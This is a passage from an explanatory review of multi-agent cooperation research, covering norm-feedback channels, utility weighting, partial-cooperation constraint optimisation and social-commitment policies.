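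The method also assumes that all the human teammates agree on the norms and that every action is clearly acceptable or unacceptable. Alkoby and colleagues exclude actions that could cause real harm, which they think a team should prohibit outright instead of teaching agents to avoid them by trial and error. The learned filter also combines the code with the current team's preferences. If a new teammate likes red next to green, the filter will misclassify some actions, and the agents will need new feedback even though the code hasn't changed.

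### What separate feedback achieved

To find out whether the second channel helps, Alkoby and colleagues compared four designs over the same ten games, with the same order of blocks. The agents received feedback on effectiveness only, on permissibility only, on both through separate channels, or on both through a single channel. In the last design, called *blended*, a negative signal could mean either that a move was ineffective or that it was unacceptable.

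| Feedback | Rows cleared | Share of permissible moves |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | Highest | Low |
| Blended | Close to effectiveness only | Low, mostly similar to effectiveness only |
| Permissibility only | Lowest | Highest |
| Separate channels | Near the upper bound in the last three games | Improved as the agents learned |

The *upper bound* is the number of rows the team could clear using only permissible moves. Alkoby and colleagues calculated it because a team that obeys a code may clear few rows even if it has learned perfectly. The agents with separate channels came close to this bound in the last three games, and their results rose and fell with it from game to game.

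The blended agents had also been told about the code, but they broke it about as often as agents that had not. They could not tell whether a move was bad for the task or for a teammate. This matters for designers who subtract a penalty for antisocial behaviour from a single reward, because their agents also receive only one number.

A team that never harmed a teammate's affinity gave up a large part of the joint goal, even if it reached the upper bound. Under the simple code, the effectiveness-only and blended agents cleared so many more rows than the others that Alkoby and colleagues left them out of the graph to keep it readable. The paper graphs these results without listing the values, so the exact loss is hard to determine.

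The evidence is also narrow. It comes from two agents with one set of preferences. A program stood in for the human teammate and gave feedback according to a fixed policy that a person had taught it, so fatigue and changes of mind did not affect the feedback. Alkoby and colleagues describe a wide range of codes, from considering only one's own preferences to never going against anyone's, and the evidence covers two of them.

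### Learning a code by watching others

A newcomer to a team may have no teacher who rates each of its moves, so it has to work out the team's rules from how its teammates behave and what they object to. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this. An agent enters a simulated place such as a café or a post office, where five to nine other agents already follow a hidden rule. The rule might forbid entering a certain zone, or require a queue to bend in a certain way. The simulation lets agents break the rule, but marks offenders with a red cross that everyone can see. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that models cannot just apply norms they already know.

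The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and then has to complete new tasks in the same place without ever breaking it. Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The tasks themselves were easy, since Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%. Designers should therefore tell agents the team's rules when they can, and rely on learning only for rules that nobody can write down.

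The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after they were punished for their own violations, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without any penalty, but gave up the belief only after being penalised itself. In a team, this means that nearly everything an agent learns about such a rule comes from violations that harm its teammates.

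Li and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with standard reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the task reward for every violation. Even after a million steps per rule, these agents reached at most 16% of their goals and completed at most 12.7% of runs without a violation. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one of the two versions reached all of its goals. Combining the task and the code in one number worked badly here too, although the blended agents in Tetris at least learned the task.

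Further training helped a small language model a little. Li and colleagues trained it on some rules and tested it on others of the same kind. Training it both to choose permissible actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%. Training it only to choose actions raised the rate to just 2%, and training it only to judge them left the rate at 0%. Even after both kinds of training, the model barely learned from watching other agents.

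The rules in NormGym do not protect anyone's preferences, and the newcomer has its own task instead of a joint goal. The other agents follow scripts and punish violations immediately and in public. In a real team, a colleague who hates a floor plan may say nothing for a week, which would make the rules harder to learn.

### Adding teammates' preferences to one's own

A team can have each agent include its teammates' preferences in what it maximises, instead of forbidding actions. *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents* (Kalenka and Jennings, 1999) proposes a principle for decisions that should serve both the agent and the whole system, and tests it on agents that unload lorries at a warehouse. *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (Hogg and Jennings, 2001) develops this work into a weighted sum taken from the economist John Harsanyi. Like the weight λ,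 the sum's two weights set how much an agent values the others' *utility* (a number for how good the outcome is) relative to its own.

They tested different weights in Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires. Six *firebosses* each protect one region of a park with one, two or three bulldozers, and can ask to borrow a bulldozer from each other. An extra bulldozer helps the borrower put out its fire sooner, but leaves the lender less prepared for a fire of its own. Asking also takes time, during which the fire spreads. A fireboss's utility depends on how little land burns in its own region, and the team's result is the total for the park.

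Suppose a fire will burn 10 square kilometres of a fireboss's region, or 6 if it borrows a bulldozer. Lending the bulldozer raises a neighbour's expected loss from 2 to 5. The loan is worth 4 to the borrower and costs the lender 3, so it reduces the total loss from 12 to 11. Whether it happens depends on the weights:

| Weights (own : others) | Value of the loan to the borrower | Value of the loan to the lender | Result |
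|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 : 0.25 | +2.25 | −1.25 | The borrower asks and the lender refuses |
| 0.5 : 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | The loan goes ahead |
| 0.25 : 0.75 | −1.25 | +2.25 | The lender is willing but the borrower does not ask |

With equal weights, both agents calculate the same value for each loan, so they agree on which loans are worth making. With any other weights they may disagree, even if both have the same attitude. So an agent that cares too much about others can also hurt the team by not asking for help that its teammates would gladly give.

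Experimental results fit this picture. Hogg and Jennings tested the three weightings above, along with fully selfish agents (1 : 0), which ask for help but never lend, and fully selfless ones (0 : 1), which lend but never ask. Each simulation had between two and six fires, and results were averaged over 12 runs. Teams of balanced agents lost the least land. Teams of selfless agents lost more because they left spare bulldozers unused, and teams of mostly or fully selfish agents lost the most because they wasted time on requests that their teammates refused. The differences were large when bulldozers were scarce and small when every agent had three, the most an agent ever needs for one fire.

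Hogg and Jennings were surprised that agents with weights of 0.25 : 0.75 did very badly individually when bulldozers were scarce. They attribute this to scarcity making an extra bulldozer so valuable that it outweighs an agent's concern for others. Agents therefore make more requests, and their teammates refuse more of them.

Other experiments mixed selfish agents into teams of selfless or balanced ones. As the share of selfish agents rose from 25% to 75%, the selfless agents' results worsened quickly and the balanced agents' more slowly, since balanced agents do not give away a bulldozer that they need more than the agent asking for it. Adding a few selfish agents to a selfless team reduced the total loss, because they asked for spare bulldozers that no selfless agent had requested. With more selfish agents, this advantage disappeared.

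No fixed weighting was best in all conditions, so Hogg and Jennings added a controller that changes an agent's weights, and which teammates it considers, according to how many bulldozers it has and how dangerous the fire is. Agents with this controller lost less land than balanced or selfish agents, in some conditions almost 50% less. Part of the gain came from saving time, since an agent facing a dangerous fire no longer calculated how every option would affect everyone. Agents did better still when they also learned which neighbours tended to say yes. A single learner in a team of selfish agents gained little because it had no helpful teammates to find.

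These experiments favour sums partly because the sum of the agents' utilities in Phoenix is the joint goal. The team tries to save land in the whole park, and each agent's utility is the land saved in its own region. In Multiagent Tetris, the agents' colour preferences contribute nothing to the number of rows, so adding them up may satisfy the agents more but produce fewer rows.

### When to forbid and when to weigh

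Under the simple code, a fireboss could not borrow a bulldozer if the loan would leave its neighbour worse off. In the example above, one more square kilometre would burn. A veto works badly in a team whose members must regularly make sacrifices for each other, because each sacrifice breaks the rule even if everyone gains over time.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) compares similar rules in a single task. Six agents want to play with the same doll, one after another, and each enters a grid at a different point. The first agent learns where to leave the doll, and part of its reward depends on how well the others can do afterwards. When this part is the average over the possible next players, the agent leaves the doll near where most of them enter. When it is the result of the worst-off player, the agent leaves the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible.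 In a third version, the agent loses reward for making anyone worse off than at the start but gains nothing for making anyone better off. The agent then leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make agent 6 worse off.

The third version is a softer form of the simple code because it limits the penalty for harm. Neither rule gives agents a reason to help. In another experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, an agent in a shared kitchen takes one extra step to turn on the oven, which saves the next cook two steps. The agent does this because its reward includes the next cook's result. An agent that only had to avoid harm would leave the oven off.

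Sums have the opposite weakness, because a large enough benefit can justify any harm. Suppose agent 1 chooses among the same four Tetris moves by maximising effectiveness plus w times the summed change in affinity. With w = 0.5 it chooses A, which is worth 9 − 1 = 8. With w = 1 it chooses B, worth 8, and with w = 2 it chooses D, worth 10. But even with w = 2, if A's effectiveness were 20 instead of 9, A would be worth 16 and agent 1 would choose it, although agent 2 loses 4. A filter for either code would still reject A. A team should therefore use a veto when no gain for the task could justify the harm, or when it cannot foresee how large the gains from harmful actions might become.

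The simple code also needs less information than a sum. Under the code, an agent only needs to know whether each teammate gains or loses. To calculate a sum, it must also know how much, on a common scale. A member can therefore tip the result by exaggerating, as the carpenter could with the floor plan. Exaggerating does not help under the simple code, but an agent can block any teammate's move by claiming to dislike it. Hogg and Jennings had their agents estimate each other's utilities from past dealings, and considered the calculation practical for tens of agents but not for hundreds or thousands.

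Vetoes become more restrictive as a team grows. Suppose each move has a 20% chance of bothering any given teammate, independently of the others. With one teammate, the simple code permits 80% of moves. With five it permits 33%, and with ten only 11%. In a large team, agents would often have no permitted actions, or only useless ones.

If the team sums its members' gains and losses, the mason's problem under plan A can get worse in a larger team, because more small gains can outweigh one member's large loss. If different members lose on different days, the losses may even out over the job. If the same member always loses, as with ten repetitions of move B, the team needs another way to protect that member. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest giving more weight to agents that are worse off. For instance,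 if both Tetris agents start at zero and the one that ends up lower counts twice as much, move B scores 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and a filter based on this score would reject it.

Giving one member more weight can make another worse off. In an example from both papers, an agent can reach an exit quickly by walking through Alice's garden, but Alice then loses 20 points. The agent walks through the flowers if it gives Alice no weight, and around them if it gives her a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because a third agent, Bob, would otherwise trample the flowers, and Alice's loss of 20 now counts as 200. Bob then has to take the long way round. The simple code would forbid the fence because it makes Bob worse off, but it would also leave Alice's flowers unprotected if Bob did not follow the code.

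A team can combine the two approaches by using vetoes for a few serious harms and weighing everything else. For example, the crew might forbid assigning a colleague work that aggravates an injury, but choose the floor plan by adding up preferences. Neither part guarantees any agent an acceptable overall result. An agent whose affinity for the board is −20 can stay there for the whole game without any teammate breaking the simple code, so an agent that needs a certain outcome must also have a guaranteed minimum.

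## Guaranteeing each agent a minimum outcome of its own

Under *partial cooperation*, an agent works for the joint goal only as long as its own outcome does not fall below a set minimum. For example, if the construction crew guarantees each member a preference score of at least 0, it cannot choose plan A, which leaves the mason at −6, but it can choose plan B, where nobody scores below 2. Zivan, Grubshtein and colleagues proposed the model in *Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Search* (2012) with workplaces in mind, where employees have their own interests but accept some inconvenience for the organisation.

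*Scheduling Meetings by Agents* (Grubshtein, Gershman and colleagues, 2008) describes a typical case, in which a professor, Phil, wants an extra meeting with his assistant Alice. The meeting is worth 16 points to Phil and 11 to Alice. The best schedule that includes it moves two other meetings, so Phil loses 3 points, Alice 5, and a second assistant, Anna, 2. The three together gain 27 − 10 = 17 points, but Anna gets nothing in return for her loss because she will not attend the extra meeting, so the simple social code would forbid the change. Partial cooperation permits it if Anna can tolerate a loss of 2.

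### Scheduling as an optimisation problem

Researchers treat this as a *distributed constraint optimization problem*. Each agent controls a variable, such as the time of a meeting it organises, and picks its value from a finite list. A *constraint* links two or more variables and assigns a cost to each combination of their values. Agents that share a constraint are *neighbours*, and they exchange messages to find the values with the lowest total cost, without handing all their preferences to a central planner.

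In the standard version, a constraint costs every agent involved the same amount, so a change that helps the agent making it also helps the team. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2014) lets the same combination of choices cost different agents different amounts. In its two-agent example, one agent can lower its own cost from 4 to 1 by switching, which raises the other's from 3 to 6. The paper still assumes that agents cooperate fully, following the algorithm even when it leaves them worse off. Partial cooperation drops this assumption.

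The joint goal in this model is to minimize the sum of the agents' own costs, as in Hogg and Jennings' forest-fire simulation. A team with a goal separate from those costs, such as finishing a house, could pursue it under the same individual limits.

### The condition for an acceptable solution

Grubshtein, Zivan and Meisels (2012), in *Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search*, define the limits with two numbers for each agent i:

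- The *reference cost* µᵢ is what the agent would pay if everyone acted selfishly.
- The *tolerance* τᵢ ≥ 0 is the largest increase over µᵢ that the agent accepts. The papers write it as λ, but it has nothing to do with the weight λ on teammates' rewards.

A solution o is *feasible* if cᵢ(o) ≤ µᵢ + τᵢ for every agent i, where cᵢ(o) is the agent's cost under o and τᵢ is its tolerance. The team looks for the feasible solution with the lowest total cost. If every tolerance is zero, no agent can end up worse off than under selfish behaviour. If the tolerances are large enough, every solution is feasible and the agents cooperate fully.

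Suppose the carpenter, the mason and the electrician each organise one weekly meeting, which all three attend. They first choose the times selfishly, and each ends up with a cost of 10. The mason could then move its meeting to Tuesday or Thursday:

| Mason's meeting | Carpenter | Mason | Electrician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Moves to Tuesday | 13 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
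| Moves to Thursday | 11.5 | 8 | 8 | 27.5 |

With a tolerance of 20% of the reference cost, τ is 2 and nobody's cost may exceed 12. Tuesday has the lowest total cost, but the carpenter's cost would be 13, so only Thursday is feasible. The guarantee raises the team's total by 3.5 compared with Tuesday. With a tolerance of 40%, the limit is 14 and the team can choose Tuesday. With 10%, the limit is 11 and the meeting is not moved.

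Whether the tolerance is a fixed amount or a percentage affects how much each agent can lose. The definition adds a fixed amount, but Grubshtein and colleagues test values of 0.4 and 0.8, which presumably stand for 40% and 80%, since their agents' costs average well over 100. *Socially Motivated Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search* (Ze’evi, Zivan and Lev, 2018) explicitly uses a percentage, with a limit of µᵢ(1 + τᵢ). With a percentage, agents that start out worse off must accept larger losses. At 20%, an agent's cost may rise by up to 6 if its reference cost is 30, but by at most 2 if its reference cost is 10. A fixed amount avoids this, although an agent that did badly in the selfish phase still gets a poor guarantee.

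A designer can also compare each agent's outcome with the worst it could expect in a Nash equilibrium, as *Cost of Cooperation for Scheduling Meetings* does (Grubshtein and Meisels, 2010). In the paper's simple two-person scheduling game, maximising the smaller of the two gains leaves neither agent below that level. This is a weak guarantee if the worst equilibrium is very bad. *A distributed cooperative approach for optimizing a family of network games*, by the same researchers, guarantees each agent at least what it would gain in a Bayesian equilibrium, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium for agents that are uncertain about each other's payoffs.

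### How agents find a feasible solution

Finding the best solution takes too long in large problems, so these teams usually use *local search*, in which agents start from some solution and improve it step by step. Grubshtein and colleagues designed an algorithm called Asymmetric Gain Coordination (AGC) that only ever visits feasible solutions. The agents start from the reference solution, tell their neighbours their current values, and then repeat three steps:

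1. Each agent looks for a value that would lower its own cost. It sends this value to its neighbours, along with the amount it would save.
2. Each agent compares its neighbours' proposals and its own. Among those that would keep its own cost within its limit, it picks the one with the largest saving. It sends a refusal to every neighbour except the one whose proposal it picked.
3. An agent that has a proposal and received no refusal makes the change and tells its neighbours.

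In the example, the mason might first propose Tuesday, which would lower its cost by 5. The carpenter's cost would rise to 13, so the carpenter refuses and nothing changes. In a later cycle, the mason proposes Thursday, which would lower its cost by 2. Every agent's cost would stay below 12, so if nobody has proposed a larger saving, the mason receives no refusal and moves the meeting.

Agents accept only one proposal at a time because two changes that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. If the mason and the electrician each propose a move that would raise the carpenter's cost by 1.5, the carpenter could accept either move but not both, because together they would raise its cost to 13.

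The algorithm can also get stuck. If the mason proposes Tuesday in every cycle, the carpenter keeps refusing. The mason refuses any neighbour's proposal that saves less than 5, so the team may stay at a total of 30 even though Thursday is available. AGC therefore doesn't require agents to propose their best value, and a designer can make them explore more by varying which improvement they propose.

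A second algorithm, Goods-MGM, lets agents exceed their limits temporarily. An agent above its limit sends a neighbour a "NoGood" message, which forbids that neighbour's current value. The agent then subtracts the cost that value imposes on it from its total and, if it is still above the limit, moves on to the next neighbour. It lifts a ban with a "Good" message when the situation that led to the ban changes. An agent whose values are all forbidden returns to its reference value and asks its neighbours to return to theirs. Otherwise, an agent changes its value if it can reduce cost by more than any of its neighbours can.

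Agents can also run a search algorithm that ignores the limits, then filter its results. Grubshtein and colleagues do this by adapting an earlier *anytime mechanism*, which keeps the best solution found so far. The agents form a tree, and each passes up the total cost of its branch and whether every agent in that branch accepts the solution. The agent at the top stores a solution only if all agents accept it and it costs less than the best one so far. This agent stores the reference solution at the start, so the result is always feasible. But the search gets no feedback from the filter, so it may spend the whole run on solutions that at least one agent rejects, and then return the reference solution.

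### Solution quality and the price of the guarantee

Grubshtein and colleagues tested these algorithms on random problems with 100 agents and ten values per agent. The agents behaved selfishly for 100 steps to produce the reference solution and then searched for another 1,900 cycles. The researchers compared the results with those of four existing algorithms, each run with the filter.

When each pair of agents had a 10% chance of sharing a constraint, Goods-MGM and AGC found solutions with much lower totals than the other algorithms did, at tolerances of both 0.4 and 0.8. When every agent had only five neighbours, the limits were easier to meet. AGC still did best at 0.4, but MGM2, an existing algorithm that ignores the limits, did best at 0.8. When the limits are loose, many of the low-total solutions that MGM2 visits meet them anyway, so it works well to search for a low total and then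 discard solutions that break the limits. When the limits are tight, the search itself has to take them into account.

These tests compare algorithms that all respect the limits, so they don't measure how much the guarantee worsens the team's result. Zivan and colleagues compared partially cooperative search with the selfish reference solution and with the best solution that ignores the limits. Total cost fell as the tolerance rose, but even the best version of the search had a higher total cost than the solution that ignores the limits.

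The total cost also depended on when agents could object. It was lowest when they could reject any complete solution, and highest when they had to avoid every step that might lead to an unacceptable one. In a third version, agents ignored bad outcomes that they thought their teammates were unlikely to choose, and the total cost was closer to the lowest than to the highest. A team therefore loses less if its members accept risks during the search in return for a veto on the result. The paper shows these results in a graph without listing the values.

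*Scheduling Meetings by Agents* gives a rough estimate of how much a softer guarantee lowers a team's total utility. Four agents scheduled ten meetings in nine time slots, and the quality of each agent's schedule was measured as its utility divided by the utility of an ideal schedule. An agent lost 15% of its utility if quality fell below a set level, and 50% if it fell more than 20 percentage points below that level. Levels up to 0.5 did not reduce the team's total utility, but a level of 0.9 reduced it by about 20%. That 20% includes the penalties, so the meetings that took place lost a smaller share of their value.

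### Different tolerances for different teammates

People often accept more inconvenience for some colleagues than for others. *Subjective Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search* (Eisen, Mor and Zivan, 2014) therefore gives agent i a separate tolerance τᵢ(j) for each neighbour j, which limits the loss from constraints that involve j. The overall tolerance still applies. It must be at least the largest separate tolerance and at most the sum of the separate tolerances; otherwise one of the limits would never matter.

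For instance, the carpenter might have an overall tolerance of 2, but a tolerance of only 1.5 for the mason and 1 for the electrician. It would then accept the mason's move to Thursday, which causes it a loss of 1.5, but refuse a move by the electrician that caused it the same loss.

Eisen and colleagues tested four algorithms on problems with 50 agents and random tolerances, using the filter to enforce every limit. Three of the algorithms ignored the separate tolerances and stopped finding better solutions after the first few cycles. The fourth, a version of Goods-MGM that took them into account, kept improving and found the lowest-cost solutions. This shows that the search has to take the limits into account, but not that a team benefits from having them. Each added limit can only rule out solutions, so separate tolerances make sense if agents really have such preferences. Otherwise, they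 just raise the team's cost.

### Tolerance that changes with an agent's wealth

With a fixed limit, an agent has to be willing to give away everything it gains. Suppose the carpenter has a reference cost of 10 and a limit of 12, and its cost falls to 7. Teammates can now raise it by 5 before the carpenter objects. Ze’evi and colleagues consider this unrealistically generous and compare three types of agent:

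- A *fixed* agent (type 1 in the paper) keeps the same reference cost throughout.
- A *budget* agent (type 2) lowers its reference cost by d/(1 + τ) whenever its own cost falls by d. This lowers its limit, µ(1 + τ), by exactly d, so the agent keeps what it gains.
- A *reciprocal* agent (type 3) does this only for gains from its own actions. When a teammate's action lowers its cost, the limit stays the same and the agent is willing to give the gain back.

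With τ = 0.2, the three types react as follows when the carpenter's cost falls from 10 to 7:

| Type of agent | New limit | Loss it would still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 | 5 |
| Budget | 9 | 2 |
| Reciprocal, after its own action | 9 | 2 |
| Reciprocal, after a teammate's action | 12 | 5 |

A budget agent's limit does not rise again when its cost rises, so losses use up its budget and later gains do not refill it. If the carpenter's cost goes from 10 to 11.5 and back to 10, its limit is then 10.5, and it will accept a further increase of only 0.5. This protects agents from repeated losses. In Multiagent Tetris, for example, a budget agent with a tolerance of 3 would accept move B, which loses it 3 points, only once.

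Ze'evi and colleagues also found a weakness in AGC. Its agents propose changes that lower their own cost and consider their teammates only when someone would exceed a limit. For example, if moving the mason's meeting to Friday made the costs 11.5, 8 and 11.5, AGC would permit the move because it lowers the mason's cost by 2 and keeps everyone below 12, even though the total rises from 30 to 31.

Their algorithm, Socially Motivated AGC, adds a round of messages before the proposals. Each agent tells its neighbours which of their values would push it over its limit (a *taboo*), which values it would like them to choose (a *vote*), or both. A vote can be a yes or no, or state the exact cost. Each agent then adds up its own and its neighbours' preferences, with weights that sum to 1. It drops taboo values and values with a negative sum, then picks one of the rest at random, with better values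 more likely. The remaining steps are the same as in AGC, except that agents compare these combined gains instead of individual savings.

In the example, the carpenter declares Tuesday taboo. If votes state the change in cost and have equal weights, the mason also drops Friday, because it would lower the mason's cost by 2 but raise its teammates' cost by 3. Thursday remains, and the mason can propose it in the first cycle.

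Ze'evi and colleagues tested five versions of this algorithm with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.8. On random problems, every version found better solutions than AGC and Goods-MGM. Taboos helped most at 0.1, where few solutions are feasible and ruling out the others early is useful. On graph-colouring problems, AGC and Goods-MGM were competitive with some of the new versions.

The difference was clearest in meeting scheduling, with 100 agents, 50 meetings and a tolerance of 0.1. Each participant has its own variable for the time of each meeting, and the participants' times have to match. An agent that changes its time alone misses the meeting, so agents that look only at their own costs rarely find a better time together. AGC and Goods-MGM did badly, while the new algorithm raised attendance, which started at about 75%, by roughly 4% to 20%, depending on the version. Yes-or-no votes worked best.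 Ze'evi and colleagues suggest that more detailed votes only add noise, because the penalty for missing a meeting is the same for every agent.

### When less willing agents did better

Fixed agents are the most willing to make sacrifices, and budget agents the least. But more willing agents didn't always produce better results. In meeting scheduling, reciprocal agents did better than budget agents in every version of the algorithm, and better than fixed agents when agents shared either taboos alone or taboos with exact costs. In the graph-colouring problems, when agents shared only taboos, budget agents found low-cost solutions and fixed agents found high-cost ones.

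The cause must be the local search. A search that always finds the best feasible solution could not do worse with a looser limit, because a looser limit only adds solutions to choose from. A likely explanation is that more tolerant agents also accept more bad moves, such as moving the mason's meeting to Friday. Agents that share only taboos do not tell each other about losses within their limits, so nothing else stops such moves. A designer who cannot improve the search may therefore get a better result by making the agents less tolerant.

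Ze'evi and colleagues tested only teams in which all agents were of the same type and gave their neighbours equal weight, so we don't know how a few budget agents would affect a team of fixed ones. In their tests, fixed agents revealed far more about their preferences than the other types did. Sharing only taboos revealed about as much as AGC did but led to significantly better solutions.

Later work on these optimisation problems has mainly improved the search. *AsymDPOP* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) solves asymmetric problems exactly without requiring agents to hand over their private cost functions. *GDBA Revisited* (2025) improves a local search that escapes poor solutions by adding penalties to costly constraints. It limits how large the penalties can grow and has agents coordinate their updates. Both methods aim for a low total cost, so a team would still have to add a guaranteed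 minimum for each agent.

### Claiming a higher minimum than one needs

All the experiments on partial cooperation use agents that apply their true limits. An agent could do better for itself by claiming a lower tolerance than it has. If the carpenter claims to tolerate only 10%, its limit is 11 and it can refuse the move to Thursday. Its cost then stays at 10 instead of rising to 11.5, but the team's total stays at 30 instead of falling to 27.5. Claiming a reference cost of 9 would have the same effect, because the limit would then be 10.8 even with a tolerance of 20%. The teammates may be unable to detect either lie, since each agent's costs are private.

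In *Algorithmic and Game-theoretic Approaches to Group Scheduling*, Lee treats manipulation as one of the less obvious difficulties of scheduling and assumes agents are truthful when designing efficient scheduling algorithms. If every team member claims zero tolerance, the team can only choose solutions that leave nobody worse off than the reference solution, so it loses the advantage that partial cooperation has over that stricter rule.

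A false minimum can block a solution but can't force the team to choose a particular one, so it gives a liar less power than exaggerating preferences does when the team adds them up. It can also backfire. If the carpenter refuses the mason's move to Thursday, the electrician might not make a later move of its own that would have saved the carpenter 4. Honesty also helps when teammates reciprocate, because they accept larger losses after others have helped them, and an agent that refuses every sacrifice rarely helps anyone.

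A designer who knows the agents' costs can avoid the problem by setting the limits instead of asking for them. Even then, agents may agree to a solution and later abandon it for one they prefer. Grubshtein and colleagues note that these agreements depend on enforcement, such as a tax on agents that break them, or on trust that the others will comply.

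## Keeping agents on team tasks when other work pays them more

An agent that accepts a fair plan can still receive a better offer before it has done its part. The carpenter may promise to build a staircase on Thursday and then hear from a neighbour who will pay more for a fence that day. If the carpenter builds the fence, it keeps the neighbour's money, but the whole crew is worse off without the staircase.

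Sullivan, Glass and colleagues (1999), in *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork*, modelled this choice in a simulation called SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments). Their example is a team that maintains a university's computers. A member who has promised to upgrade an operating system gets a ticket to a lecture at the same hour, and *defaults* if it breaks the promise. A week in SPIRE goes as follows:

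1. A central scheduler divides the week's tasks among the agents. The tasks are the same every week, and each takes one agent one of the week's 40 time slots.
2. Randomly chosen agents receive outside offers, each of which clashes with one of their tasks.
3. An agent that accepts an offer defaults on the task. If a teammate is free at that time, it does the task and earns the income. Otherwise the task stays undone.
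4. Every default costs the group something, and all members split this cost equally.

The joint goal is to complete the schedule. Team tasks are worth between 5 and 100, and offers of other work are worth between 100 and 195, so agents have a strong reason to default on their team tasks.

### What an agent calculates before it leaves

An agent first compares its current income from staying on the task with its current income from defaulting to take another offer. It earns the value of the task if it stays, or the value of the offer minus its share of the group cost if it defaults. For example, suppose an agent in a team of six has a task worth 8 and gets an offer of 12, and a default costs the group 6. The agent gets 12 − 6/6 = 11 by defaulting and 8 by staying, so defaulting raises its current income by 3.

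It then estimates how much the default will reduce its income in later weeks, when the team may give it worse tasks or pay it less. It multiplies a loss k weeks ahead by δᵏ, where δ is a discount factor below 1. If the agent does not know when the team will break up, it sums the infinite series δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose the default lowers the agent's income by 4 in every later week. With δ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1 and the future loss is 4, more than the gain of 3, so the agent stays. With δ = 0.4, the multiplier is 2/3 and the loss is about 2.7, so it leaves. The agent is indifferent at δ = 3/7, or about 0.43.

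The agent's five teammates also lose 1 each. If nobody takes over the task, the default raises the agent's current income by 3 and lowers the team's total by 2. But if a teammate with nothing else to do takes it over, that teammate earns 8 and the team's total rises by 6 instead. A team that forbade all defaults would lose this extra income.

The 1999 simulations made the difference larger. In a team of 12, dropping a task cost the group about 109 if there was a replacement. If there wasn't, it cost the group an additional four times the task's value. If an agent drops a task worth 50 for an offer of 145 and there is a replacement, the agent gains 86 now and the team's total income rises by 36. Without a replacement, the agent still gains 69, but the team's total falls by 214. An agent that considers only its current income would drop the task in both cases.

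Sullivan and colleagues tested agents whose defaults had no later consequences for them. The agents accepted over 90% of the offers. After subtracting the cost of defaults, the group lost about 2.7 times as much on its tasks as it would have earned by completing them all. Even with the outside income, the average agent lost money overall because it had to pay its share of everyone else's defaults.

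A known end date weakens the later consequences. With δ = 0.5 and one week left, the agent in the example has only 0.5 × 4 = 2 to lose, so it leaves. In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, Glass and Grosz (2003) compared 12 agents that knew their team would last 52 weeks with 12 that did not know when it would end. The two teams began to differ clearly about ten weeks before the end, and by the last week, agents that knew the end date defaulted nearly three times as often. Glass and Grosz therefore advise designers not to tell agents exactly how long a commitment will last.

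### Two social-commitment policies

A *social-commitment policy* is a team's rule for how breaking a commitment changes an agent's later tasks or income. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, compared two such policies. Both give each agent a score and update it at the end of every week:

new score = k × old score − ρ₁d − ρ₂D

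Here d is the number of the agent's defaults that week with a replacement, and D is the number without one. The decay factor k (α in the paper) determines how fast the team forgets old defaults. It was 0.5 in the experiments.

The *ranking-based* policy uses ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 5. An agent whose score starts at 0 and who defaults twice with a replacement and once without one drops to −7. If it then keeps all its commitments, its score recovers to −3.5 after one week and about −0.4 after four. The scheduler gives the agent with the highest score the ten most valuable tasks, the next agent the next ten, and so on, then assigns the remaining tasks at random.

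The *discount-based* policy assigns all tasks at random but pays less for ten of each agent's tasks. Here ρ₁ = −1 and ρ₂ = −1.1, so defaults raise the score x, and a high score is bad. The agent receives the following share of the income from those ten tasks, before a further reduction for the group's reputation:

1.04 / (1 + e^((x − 5)/1.5))

An agent that defaults once a week, always with a replacement, settles at a score of 2 and keeps 92% of this income. With three defaults a week it settles at 6 and keeps 35%, and with five it settles at 10 and keeps 4%. The curve is flat at both ends, so the penalty for an occasional default is small, but an agent whose reputation is already ruined also loses little by defaulting again. The further reduction for the group, usually less than 20%, represents customers who pay less to an unreliable team.

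Under the ranking policy, an agent's later income is hard to predict because it depends on how often the others default. An agent knows only its own rank this week and last week. It guesses from the change how many teammates defaulted, assumes the same number will default again, and asks the scheduler which tasks it would then receive. Under the discount policy, an agent can calculate most of the income it would lose by defaulting from its own score.

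However, the discount policy takes income away from the team, and in SPIRE nobody receives that money. The ranking policy only redistributes the good tasks, but it is less effective on an agent that no teammate can replace. If only one agent can do a valuable task, it gets the task at full pay however low its score is.

Ranking agents deters defaults only if the best tasks are clearly better than the rest. In 1999, Sullivan and colleagues increased the total number of tasks but always assigned 120 of them by rank. They expected fewer defaults, because a busier team has fewer replacements available, but agents generally defaulted more often until every agent was busy in every slot. With more tasks to choose from, the top 120 had more similar values, so a low-ranked agent lost less. When Grosz and colleagues kept the share of tasks assigned by rank constant, defaults fell as the schedule filled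 up.

### Brownie points

An agent can also have its own reason to stay. Glass and Grosz gave agents *brownie points*, which measure how responsible an agent considers itself to have been. The points are hidden from teammates and do not affect which tasks the agent gets. The agent gains offer/task points when it turns down an offer and loses task²/offer points when it defaults, so it gains more for turning down a lucrative offer and loses more for abandoning an important task.

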